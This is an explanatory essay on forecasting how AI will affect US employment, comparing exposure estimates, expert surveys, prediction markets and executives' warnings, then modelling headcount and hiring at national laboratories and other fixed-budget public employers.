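One of the most quoted numbers about automation is an exposure estimate. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Working with a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether each of 70 occupations could be fully automated. They then used a statistical model to extend these judgements to 702 occupations, based on O*NET descriptions. They thought that automation might take a decade or two, and they did not estimate how many jobs would disappear.

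Many readers took the 47% as a forecast of job losses anyway. Total US employment then grew by 13.0% between 2014 and 2024. That growth refutes the popular reading but not the original estimate, since new jobs can outnumber lost ones and two decades from 2013 end in 2033. ITIF (2017), a technology-policy think tank, called such projections immaterial or inaccurate. It calculated that technology created about six jobs for every ten it removed between 2010 and 2015, the best ratio since the 1950s. A fairer test is to look at the occupations that researchers had considered at risk. BLS cites one such study, by Michael Handel (2022), in concluding that technology has tended to change occupations gradually.

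Goldman Sachs estimated in March 2023 that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation. This figure adds up parts of jobs, so if AI could do a quarter of the work of four people, it rises by one full-time job, but all four may keep theirs.

Goldman's later estimates cover US workers who would lose their jobs or have to move to new ones, so they can't be checked against the 300 million. Lichtenberg traces how they changed. In August 2025 Goldman's economists expected AI to displace 6% to 7% of workers if employers adopted it widely, with a range of 3% to 14%. By June 2026 the figure was about 9%, or 15 million people over a decade. In October, Goldman economist Joseph Briggs put it at up to 9%, with slower hiring reducing employment by another 3%. The August 2025 and October estimates both assume that AI eventually raises productivity by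 15%, so the increase must come from other assumptions about how productivity gains lead to job losses.

Fifteen million layoffs spread evenly over ten years would be 125,000 a month, which would add only about 8% to current US layoffs.

Briggs doesn't expect job losses to come at a steady pace. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, has dropped during recessions and stayed roughly level in between. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Suppose a forecaster expects an occupation to shrink by 2% over five years without a recession, and sees a 30% chance of a recession that raises unemployment by three points. That recession would add 12 points to the decline, for a total of 14%. The probability-weighted average is a 5.6% decline,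 but neither outcome is close to that, so it is better to publish both.

### Asking experts

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Participants forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first on their own view of how AI will develop and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

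- Slow: AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days.
- Rapid: AI outperforms all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how many employers use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows their median forecasts. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

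| | 2025 | 2050, economists' own view | 2050, slow | 2050, rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment rate | about 4% | 5% | – | 6% |
| White-collar share of the labour force | 20.4% | 22.0% | – | about 20% |
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | – | 3.5% |

The median economist expects unemployment of only 6% even if AI outperforms every paralegal. Most of the lost work would show up as people leaving the labour force, so a forecaster who tracks only unemployment could miss most of the effect these economists expect.

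The white-collar row shows a share of the labour force, which is smaller in the rapid scenario, so it understates the fall in white-collar workers. There were about 12.8 white-collar workers for every 100 adults in 2025 (62.6% participation × a 20.4% white-collar share), and there would be about 11.0 in the rapid scenario, which is 14% fewer. Superforecasters expected a much larger fall in that scenario. Their medians, 54.6% participation and a 16% white-collar share, imply 8.7 per 100 adults, about a third fewer than in 2025.

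Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million of the missing workers in the rapid scenario. The forecast for labour force participation is 4.2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. That is about 11 million of roughly 270 million adults, which they round down. This assumes that AI has almost no effect on participation in the slow scenario. But the Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, expects participation of about 62.2% in 2050, and the rapid forecast implies 19 million fewer people in the labour force than that. The estimate of 10 million therefore depends heavily on how much of the decline would have happened without AI.

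The economists were also very unsure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, gives an 80% range of 45.5% to 61% for participation in 2050 under the rapid scenario. Experts' forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how fast it would arrive. Their expectations for particular occupations had no visible relationship with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, but this comparison is rough because each participant ranked only ten broad groups of occupations.

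*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* lists framing, selection and anchoring as the usual weaknesses of expert surveys. At least selection and anchoring could matter here. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) finished. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though reweighting the answers changed the results little. Participants also received historical data with each question, which may have anchored their answers to past trends.

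The survey is also already out of date. AI researchers have given consistently earlier dates for human-level AI in successive surveys, so experts have tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve. I think the 14% for the rapid scenario would be higher if the survey ran today. Nobody can check the forecasts against outcomes until 2030.

Forecasting platforms avoid the delay by letting people update their answers at any time. The median user forecast on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is that total US employment will be 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035, apparently compared with 2025. Its forecasters also expect significant reductions in the number of lawyers, financial specialists and software developers over the next decade, while BLS projects growth for lawyers and developers. The Metaculus forecasts don't just follow exposure scores, since forecasters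 expect only a mild decline for teachers, who have high scores, and expect robots to begin displacing warehouse workers, who have low ones.

However, half of the hub's questions have 27 or fewer active forecasters, according to Metaculus, so the overall number does not reflect the judgment of thousands of people.

### Asking employers

Employers are poor at predicting what they will do, even though they know their own plans better than any economist does. In a November 2026 poll by ResumeTemplates.com, a company that provides CV templates, 56% of US managers expected their employer to cut staff in early 2027 (21% said definitely and 35% probably). EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026) reports this alongside Challenger, Gray & Christmas's count of 617,189 announced job cuts from January to October 2026, down 44% from a year earlier. The poll and the count cover different periods, so the poll could still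 prove right.

The bigger problem is that the poll measures the share of managers who expect cuts, which is a poor guide to how many jobs would be lost. At the current layoff rate, an average employer of 1,000 people lays off about 30 in a quarter, so a manager who expects "layoffs" may be expecting nothing unusual. If 56% of employers, all the same size, each cut 2% of their staff, they would cut 1.1% of jobs, well below the normal quarterly rate of 3%.

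A forecaster can correct for overstatement if the same survey also collects data on what happened later, as the McKinsey surveys did. That correction doesn't apply to other questions or pollsters. For polls with no follow-up, I would give the answers very little weight and instead use data on job openings and hires, which record what employers have done.

### Predictions from people who build AI

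The best-known warning about office jobs came in May 2025 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his view that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years.

The earliest date in the prediction has passed without such a rise in unemployment. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports unemployment of 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and 6.9 million unemployed people, down from 7.8 million. The latest date is May 2030, so the prediction could still come true. Ten per cent unemployment would mean about 17 million people out of work. The last comparable rise outside the pandemic, from 4.4% to 10.0%, began in 2007, took about two and a half years and was driven by a financial crisis.

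The two parts of the warning are also hard to reconcile. Early-career workers in the two most exposed fifths of occupations held about 4.2% of all jobs in the ADP sample in November 2022, so halving their number would remove about 2.1% of all jobs. If everyone who lost such a job kept looking and found nothing, unemployment would rise from 4% to about 6%. It would reach 10% only if "entry-level" covered far more jobs, or if many experienced workers lost their jobs too.

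Amodei's public position has varied since then. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, describes a January 2026 essay in which Amodei called AI a general substitute for human labour. In May, Amodei suggested that people whose jobs were 90% automated would expand the remaining 10%, and in June, that lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology. In July, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reported no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude. McCrory doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

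Other forecasters keep pushing back the date when they expect AI to displace workers. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman's economists wrote in November that 2026 had begun with fears of a wave of AI layoffs, but that the layoff rate had stayed historically low. New claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week over four weeks, the lowest in the series. Goldman now expects AI to displace more workers from 2028 onwards. This may well be right, but a forecast can't be proved wrong if its date keeps moving, so it is worth writing down now what would have to happen in 2028 for this one to be right.

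Labour economist Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects no persistent mass unemployment. Berger thinks that change will take years or decades overall, though it will sometimes be fast in a single occupation, and that recessions will still cause most of the changes in unemployment.

### AI timelines as an input

Forecast timelines for AI progress have shortened quickly. The AI Futures Project, which publishes such forecasts, tracks a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved the median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group shortened its dates slightly again in its second update. A further update in November 2026 gave the unanimous forecast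 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

None of these dates is a forecast of layoffs. Most companies would rather lose their accountants than their electricity, but they still employ accountants. Similarly, a company with an Automated Coder might keep its engineers if they and the AI together produce more than the AI alone.

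A job forecast based on an AI timeline also needs an estimate of how fast employment falls once AI can do the work. A Metaculus forecaster suggests photographic process workers as a guide. Their number halved between 2010 and 2015, a fall of about 13% a year, when digital cameras had made most of the work obsolete. This is a fast case, because AI can rarely do everything in a job. Suppose an occupation shrinks at this rate from the day AI can do its work. By the end of 2030, it will be 34% smaller if that day comes at the end of 2027, and 13% smaller if it comes at the end of 2029. The two-year difference matters a great deal for a forecast to 2030, but hardly at all for a forecast to the end of 2027.

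### One question, several answers

The methods are easier to compare on a single question, such as how many people will work in the US compared with 2025. The economists forecast participation and unemployment instead of jobs, so their rows are calculated by assuming that participation moves in a straight line between their forecasts for 2030 (61.0% on their own view and about 59% under rapid progress) and those for 2050, and that the adult population grows by 4% in ten years. Each extra percentage point of population growth would add about one point to the change in the number of people working. Amodei's row is calculated with a labour force that stays the same size.

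| Source | Year | Employment compared with 2025 | Unemployment in that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLS | 2035 | +3.5% | Normal, by assumption |
| Economists, own view | 2035 | About −1% | 5% |
| Metaculus | 2035 | −4% | Forecasters may include a rise |
| Economists, rapid scenario | 2035 | About −5% | 6% |
| Goldman Sachs | Over a decade | No net figure; up to 9% of workers displaced | Not given |
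| Amodei | By May 2030 | −6% to −17% | 10% to 20% |

The BLS and Metaculus forecasts differ by about 13 million jobs. Much of the difference comes from the full-employment assumption, which BLS must apply and Metaculus forecasters can ignore. The two hardly differ for 2027. Growth at the average BLS rate would add about 0.7% in two years, and Metaculus forecasts 1%.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve and overestimated how quickly jobs would be lost. For the next year or two, I would start from the recent trend and adjust it only slightly. The trend is a much weaker guide to 2035, because all the evidence that trends predict well comes from periods when technology changed more slowly.

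### Writing a forecast that can be scored

Many of these predictions can't be scored. Amodei said that AI "could" cause high unemployment, which wouldn't be proved wrong if unemployment stayed low. McCrory's forecast has a date, but if unemployment rises, people will argue about whether AI was the reason. Berger defines mass unemployment as unemployment on the scale of 2009 to 2013 but lasting longer, but gives no date or probability. A version of Berger's forecast that could be scored would be "a 5% chance that US unemployment stays above 7% for more than five years in a row, starting before 2036".

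The steps below use the early-career employment gap as an example. The numbers are illustrations.

1. **Choose an outcome that somebody will publish.** Forecast the gap itself, not the part of it that AI caused, because no agency will ever publish that part. Check that the outcome would move if you were right. If AI mainly reduces hiring, the unemployment rate may not move.
2. **Name the data series and the method.** Here it would be the kept-pace gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, from the ADP records. The researchers also publish a within-firm estimate, which gives different numbers. Say what happens if the series stops or the method changes.
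3. **Fix the date.** For example, use the gap for December 2027 as first published. Without "first published", a later revision could change the result.
4. **Write down a baseline before your own forecast.** The gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. No change gives 19%, and the same trend for another 18 months gives about 25%. A forecast that does worse than both has added nothing.
5. **Give a range with a probability.** A forecaster might expect 23%, with an 80% chance of a result between 17% and 30%. The low end allows for hiring to recover. If a recession would change the answer a lot, give a second forecast for that case and the probability of a recession.
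6. **List the evidence that would change the forecast, with amounts.** For example, "if young workers' hiring rate in exposed occupations matches the rate elsewhere for two quarters, I will lower 23% to 20%". Doing this in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news later.
7. **Score it.** For a yes-or-no question, square the difference between the probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0. A 5% forecast scores 0.0025 if the event doesn't happen and about 0.9 if it does, and lower is better. For an 80% range, take its width and add ten times the distance by which the result missed it. The range of 17% to 30% scores 13 if the gap turns out to be 27%. A cautious range of 10% to 40% scores 30. But if the gap is 32%, the narrow range scores 13 + 10 × 2, or 33, and the cautious one wins.

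## Government laboratories and similar employers

Most of the reasoning so far assumes that an employer has customers who buy more when prices fall, but a government laboratory mostly has no such customers. Congress decides most of the income of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, which look after nuclear weapons, run particle accelerators and develop new materials. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) puts the number of scientists and engineers at more than 40,000. AI can speed up much of their work, but this affects their jobs differently than it would at a business that sells to customers.

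### What a fixed budget does

The number of people a laboratory can afford is:

headcount = (budget − other costs) ÷ average cost of a post

This formula does not include the time that AI saves. If scientists finish their data analysis 10% sooner, the laboratory still has the same money to pay them. It usually also has a backlog of useful, unfunded projects that they can start on, so the laboratory does more research with the same staff.

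Headcount changes only when something in the formula changes. Managers may move money from pay to computing, which raises other costs. Pay may rise faster than the budget. Congress may cut the budget because it expects AI to do some of the work, whether or not AI can.

Even a long backlog of research doesn't protect every job, because extra experiments need materials and equipment as well as staff time. Suppose a laboratory with a budget of $100 million a year runs 100 experiments, each costing $600,000 in pay and $400,000 in materials and equipment. If AI cuts the staff time per experiment by 10%, each one costs $940,000 and the budget covers 106. Spending on pay falls from $60 million to about $57.4 million, so the laboratory cuts about 4% of its posts even though it spends all the savings on more research. With no backlog, it would cut 10%.

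Some of a laboratory's income is a little like sales revenue. Sandia, a weapons-engineering laboratory in New Mexico and California, received $5.8 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Numbers 2025* (2026). About $1.6 billion of that came from outside the Energy Department. These outside customers might send Sandia more work if it became faster or cheaper.

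### Secret data, instruments and trainees

Laboratory staff handle classified material, personal data and unpublished results, and they can't paste these into a public chatbot. The Energy Department lists restrictions on data use, databases that don't connect and old computer systems among the obstacles to wider AI use. A laboratory can run a private copy of a model on its own network, but that copy may be older than the models sold elsewhere.

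A forecaster should apply any time saving only to work where staff can use the tool. If AI saves 10% of the hours spent on ordinary systems, but 40% of the work happens on classified systems that don't have it, the laboratory saves 6% of its hours overall.

Many posts also require a security clearance, a government background check that can take months, so a hiring cut shows up late in the number of new starters. If a laboratory recruits 320 people a year and each waits nine months for clearance, about 240 recruits are waiting at any time, and new staff keep arriving for months after managers stop making offers. Hires are the first number to fall at most employers, but here a forecaster needs to watch job offers or adverts.

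Clearances also give managers a reason to retrain the people they already have, since replacing them is slow. Because the government generally grants clearances only to US citizens, a laboratory can't move classified work abroad the way banks have moved some of their operations.

Experiments are another limit, because someone has to be in the building to run them. AI can speed up the reading, planning and analysis around an experiment much more than the experiment itself, so untested ideas can pile up.

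Suppose a team proposes 60 experiments a year and its instrument can run 50. If AI raises the number of proposals to 90, the team can still run only 50, and the backlog grows by 40 a year instead of 10. Another technician, or more hours on the instrument, would help this team more than another analyst. The technician's advantage may not last, because the Energy Department plans to invest more in automated laboratories, some of which choose and run their own experiments.

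Laboratories also have a duty to train young scientists. The Energy Department's strategy includes internships, scholarships and fellowships for people early in their careers. Law firms pay for juniors' training through routine work that AI threatens, whereas the public funds laboratory training partly for its own sake. Laboratory managers therefore have a reason to keep taking on trainees even if AI can do some of their analysis. But many trainees have contracts of only two or three years, so leaving their posts empty is one of the quickest ways to save money.

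### Contractor staff and the cuts of 2025 and 2026

Federal job counts miss most people who work at the 17 national laboratories. The Energy Department runs the National Energy Technology Laboratory itself, but contractors run the other 16 and employ their staff. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, had about 70,000 contractor staff and a peak of 1,991 federal employees early in fiscal year 2025, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration*, a report from GAO, the audit office of Congress.

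By the second quarter of fiscal year 2026, the agency had lost 236 of those federal employees, or 11.9%. This is a serious loss among the people who oversee the contracts, but only 0.3% of the combined workforce. GAO attributes it mainly to very limited hiring and a rise in departures, mostly resignations and retirements. Neither has to do with AI, and the agency's workload was at its highest since the Cold War.

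The same happened across the government. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) covers 22 large agencies, where nearly 378,000 people left during 2025 and about 127,000 joined. Their combined workforce shrank by more than 11% between December 2024 and January 2026. Presidential directives drove the cuts through incentives to resign, layoffs and limits on hiring. Reductions ranged from about 1% at the Department of Homeland Security to over 45% at the Department of Education. Political priorities explain this range much better than differences in what AI can do. Tests for an effect of AI on federal jobs should either use data that end in 2024 or remove the effect of these cuts.

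The laboratories' own cuts were smaller. Sandia's staff of nearly 17,000 fell by about 400 in 2025, the first reported fall since 2011. Lifke reports that 300 of those who left took voluntary severance and 100 were temporary staff. According to KANW's *Sandia Labs director* (2025), Laura McGill, who runs the laboratory, said the cuts fell mostly on support jobs, including administration and planning. These are also the jobs AI is most likely to affect, so a study comparing occupations at Sandia could easily attribute the cuts to AI.

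Sandia National Laboratories attributed its staff cut to budget pressures, rising costs and changing programmes, and the spending figures are consistent with that. The Albuquerque Journal's *Sandia director says ‘our impact today is real’* reports that Sandia spent a record $5.2 billion in fiscal year 2025, only about $41 million (0.8%) more than the year before. If spending on pay also grew by 0.8% while the cost of employing each person rose by 3%, that spending would cover about 2% fewer people, which is close to the cut Sandia made.

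Other laboratories have cut staff for their own reasons. Brookhaven, on Long Island, dismissed about 20 people in July 2026 and kept about 2,950. MacGowan (2026), in *Brookhaven National Laboratory lays off about 20 workers*, reports that more than half of the cuts followed the closure of its heavy-ion collider. A new collider is under construction, so some of that work will return. Janney (2025), in *Jefferson Lab seeks voluntary 7% workforce reduction*, reports a larger cut at a physics laboratory in Virginia while the Energy Department was also looking for a new operator. Forecasters should leave cuts like these out of estimates of AI's effect unless there is evidence that AI played a part.

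The loss of federal staff could still hurt laboratory jobs indirectly, because federal officials approve projects and release money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* (2026) warns that the Department of Energy may miss its goals unless it hires more people in the right areas.

### What staff at Argonne expected

The most direct evidence on how laboratory staff see AI comes from Argonne, a research laboratory near Chicago. *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (Wagman, Dearing and Chetty, 2025) draws on a survey of 66 employees and interviews with 22 of them, conducted between April and July 2024. It also uses usage records for Argo, an internal chatbot that Argonne had launched that January. Argo ran GPT-3.5, although OpenAI had released GPT-4 the year before, and some staff preferred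 outside tools because they were better.

Fewer than 10% of employees used Argo in any month, but the number of monthly users nearly tripled between February and August. In the survey, 29% agreed that language models had become essential to their work. People mostly used them for text and code that they could check easily, such as emails, reports and short programs. Many also wanted help reading the scientific literature but didn't trust the answers, and 44% raised concerns about reliability.

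Only three of the 66 mentioned job losses in their written survey answers, but many interviewees brought up the subject, and the interviewers asked managers about it directly. Most managers expected to look for different skills rather than hire fewer people. One manager of scientists thought the laboratory might need slightly fewer people to run instruments and process data, and more who could adapt AI models. An operations manager had begun to care less about applicants' writing and more about whether they could hold a conversation on the phone.

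Interviewees worried mainly about jobs that need less scientific expertise, especially in communications and IT. One IT worker, who corrected database records and fixed faulty applications, expected AI to put people out of work. A communications worker had seen an AI-written publication that she felt copied her ideas, and thought that researchers already undervalued her work. A safety specialist with no software training used AI to build a working program for checking instruments in a couple of days. If many colleagues can do this, they will ask the IT department for fewer small programs, which could reduce the number of IT jobs.

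A scientist compared AI's help with programming to "having a free junior scientist" whom his group could never have afforded. AI was doing work from the backlog that nobody was going to be paid to do. But if the group later gets money for a junior post, it may decide that it no longer needs one. The same scientist expected his own job to be safe for a long time, because someone has to make sure that a laser hits the right spot.

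The study is a weak basis for a headcount forecast. It covers one laboratory, only six interviewees were listed as managers, and most participants were early users with an interest in AI. Above all, managers were predicting the effects of a chatbot that could not carry out long tasks on its own, and nobody has published a comparison of their predictions with Argonne's later hiring.

### Newer tools and the Genesis Mission

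Use has since become much more common, at least at Sandia. According to Sandia Lab News (2025), the lab's internal tool, SandiaAI Chat, had more than 15,200 total users by October 2025 and averaged 5,600 a week. That is about a third of the workforce each week. Users had sent nearly 4 million questions since May 2024, or about ten a week per weekly user, which suggests regular but fairly light use.

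In August 2025, Sandia asked its staff one question about how they felt about using AI at work. Sandia Lab News' *What Sandians are saying about the future of AI at work* reports that 79% of the 8,573 respondents saw at least some benefit. About half of the workforce replied, so if nobody else saw a benefit, the share across all staff would be about 40%. The question didn't cover jobs or how much time AI saves. Dan Turner, who leads AI work for Sandia's nuclear weapons programmes, said it would be more interesting to know how many people had seen AI transform their work. He had watched many pilot projects make progress and then struggle to grow.

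Restricted data is also becoming less of an obstacle. Sandia is joining OpenAI and Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, in a venture that uses the Los Alamos supercomputer Venado. Dille reported in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (December 2026) that the Energy Department was already deploying AI agents across its laboratories.

Much of this activity belongs to the Genesis Mission, a programme the White House launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) gives its aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, and says the country will need to train 100,000 scientists and engineers in that time. Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year. The goal alone doesn't determine what happens to jobs, since laboratories could reach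 it by doing twice the research with the same staff or the same research with half the staff. The training target suggests that the department is planning for more research rather than fewer staff.

The Genesis Mission had 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (2026) puts the programme's size at $5 billion, with 13 projects under the two New Mexico laboratories. The effect on jobs depends heavily on whether that money is new. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025) reports that the department announced $320 million for AI projects in December 2025, including $30 million for Argonne. If a scientific post costs $250,000 a year, $30 million pays for 120 people for a year.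 If the money came out of other research budgets, about as many people could lose their funding elsewhere.

Whether that is happening is in dispute. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, who leads the programme, denied reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said that Congress needs to provide more money for research for the effort to last. Critics in the same article found the programme's ambitions hard to reconcile with cuts at federal science agencies.

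The Argonne managers' view has probably held up better for scientists than for support staff. They expected the number of scientists to stay steady mainly because there is always more science to do, and that doesn't depend on how good AI is. Communications and IT jobs were protected in 2024 mostly because AI tools were unreliable and needed constant attention. Current agents need much less attention.

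### A forecast for a laboratory of 4,000 people

To show how these pieces combine, this example uses an invented laboratory with 2,500 scientific staff and 1,500 operations staff in areas such as IT, finance, communications and maintenance. Each year 8% of all staff leave, so the laboratory normally hires 320 people to stay at 4,000. A scientific post costs $250,000 a year and an operations post $150,000.

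Suppose managers move 2% of the scientific payroll to computing. That is $12.5 million, the cost of 50 posts, and it buys $5,000 of computing for each scientist. Suppose AI also saves 10% of operations hours, equal to the work of 150 people. Managers use half of that time for neglected work, such as overdue maintenance, and cut 75 operations posts with the other half.

The laboratory loses 125 posts, or 3% of its headcount. Since 320 people leave that year anyway, managers can make the whole cut by hiring 195 people instead of 320. Hiring falls by 39%, and the laboratory doesn't have to dismiss anyone.

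The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column compares hiring with the number needed to keep headcount steady.

| Change to the example | Posts lost | Headcount | People hired | Hiring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 125 | −3.1% | 195 | −39% |
| AI saves 5.5% of operations hours | 91 | −2.3% | 229 | −28% |
| All the saved time goes to neglected work | 50 | −1.3% | 270 | −16% |
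| Managers take all the saved time as posts | 200 | −5.0% | 120 | −63% |
| New money pays for the computing | 75 | −1.9% | 245 | −23% |
| Savings in operations pay for scientists | 80 | −2.0% | 240 | −25% |
| Only 4% of staff leave each year | 125 | −3.1% | 35 | −78% |
| The cuts take three years (first year shown) | 42 | −1.0% | 278 | −13% |
| Pay rises 3% on the same budget | about 185 | −4.7% | about 135 | −58% |

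American users of AI at work report an average time saving of 5.5%, the figure in the second row, so the 10% in the main example is fairly high for today's use. In most rows, the result depends less on how much time AI saves than on what managers do with that time. When a post is removed, its money stays in a fixed budget. In the row where operations savings pay for scientists, removing 75 operations posts releases about $11 million, enough for 45 scientists. In the main example, that money goes on something other than pay, such as equipment or electricity.

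The last row shows how easy it is to blame AI for too many of the lost posts. If pay rises by 3% and the budget stays the same, the laboratory has to give up about 117 posts without AI and about 185 with it, so AI adds roughly 70 to the loss, not 125. Some of the operations posts that AI made easier to cut would have gone anyway.

The totals also don't show which kinds of applicants are hired less often. Operations now recruits 45 people a year instead of its usual 120, a fall of 63%, and science recruits 150 instead of 200, a fall of 25%. A communications graduate would find it much harder to get a job at this laboratory, while a physicist might hardly notice the difference.

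Young physicists could still lose many openings, depending on which scientific posts stay empty. Suppose 300 of the 2,500 scientific staff are trainees on three-year contracts, so that 100 finish and 100 start each year. If all 50 lost posts are trainee posts, the intake halves that year. The loss could be larger, because trainees cost less than the average scientist. If each trainee costs $125,000, the laboratory would have to give up 100 trainee posts to release the $12.5 million, and it would take on none that year. Managers can protect training by setting the trainee intake before they decide how to pay for computing.

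These are projections. To turn them into a forecast for a real laboratory, a forecaster has to assign probabilities, starting with the budget. A 5% cut in money for pay would remove about 200 posts even without AI. A 3% rise, after allowing for higher pay, would restore nearly all of the 125. As with recessions, it is better to publish one forecast for each likely budget than an average of them. The forecast should use the laboratory's own count of regular employees on a fixed date, such as the end of the fiscal year, because federal figures exclude contractor staff.

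### Universities, defence laboratories and public agencies

The forecast that hiring will fall much faster than headcount when turnover is low applies to any employer. The rest of the forecast depends on how the employer is funded and whether it can run out of work.

University research groups are the closest match to government laboratories. A grant is a fixed sum, so a professor who spends more on computing has less to pay a research assistant. Like the laboratories, groups that run experiments queue for instruments and train young scientists. But universities also earn tuition fees, and the jobs those fees support depend on enrolment. Fewer university staff work with classified data, so AI will probably affect their jobs sooner. *How generative artificial intelligence is changing work at a national laboratory*, a study of Argonne National Laboratory, suggests that some of its findings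 about staff there extend to law firms and banks. That seems right for the concerns about data and for which jobs people worry about. It doesn't hold for headcount, because a bank keeps the money it saves and so gains more from cutting posts.

Military laboratories also do secret work that requires clearances, so AI will probably reach much of their work later. Many of their scientists are federal employees, unlike most staff at the Energy Department's laboratories, so federal hiring limits apply to them directly and federal job counts include them. Those counts now include the 2025 cuts, which makes them a poor baseline for any forecast about AI.

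Public agencies that handle claims, permits or payments also have fixed budgets, but more of their work is clerical. For *Complementarity, Augmentation, or Substitutivity?* (2026), Resh, Ming and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 assess 435 federal occupations. The model picked nine kinds of knowledge, skill and ability for each occupation and scored from 1 to 5 how far AI would support, change or replace them. White-collar occupations averaged 3.46 for support, 3.13 for change and 2.66 for replacement. Secretaries, clerks and staff who check payment vouchers had the highest replacement scores. The researchers conclude that AI will reorganise federal jobs more than eliminate them, and warn against cutting staff on the assumption that AI can replace them.

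The order of the three scores is more reliable than their size. The paper's introduction gives different averages, including 2.38 for replacement. The scores also come from one company's model, which drew on earlier exposure research to judge technology the company sells, so they aren't independent evidence. And a low replacement score doesn't mean that jobs are safe. If AI takes over a fifth of the work of ten secretaries, eight can do the rest.

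An agency's backlog also differs from a laboratory's because it can run out. Suppose an office with 100 caseworkers receives and decides 100,000 claims a year and has another 50,000 waiting. If AI lets each caseworker decide 10% more claims, the office clears an extra 10,000 a year and needs all 100 caseworkers for the five years it takes to clear the backlog. After that, 91 caseworkers can keep up with new claims. A forecast for this office should show no effect on headcount by 2028 and a fall of about 9% by 2035, unless Congress cuts the budget earlier in anticipation of the savings.
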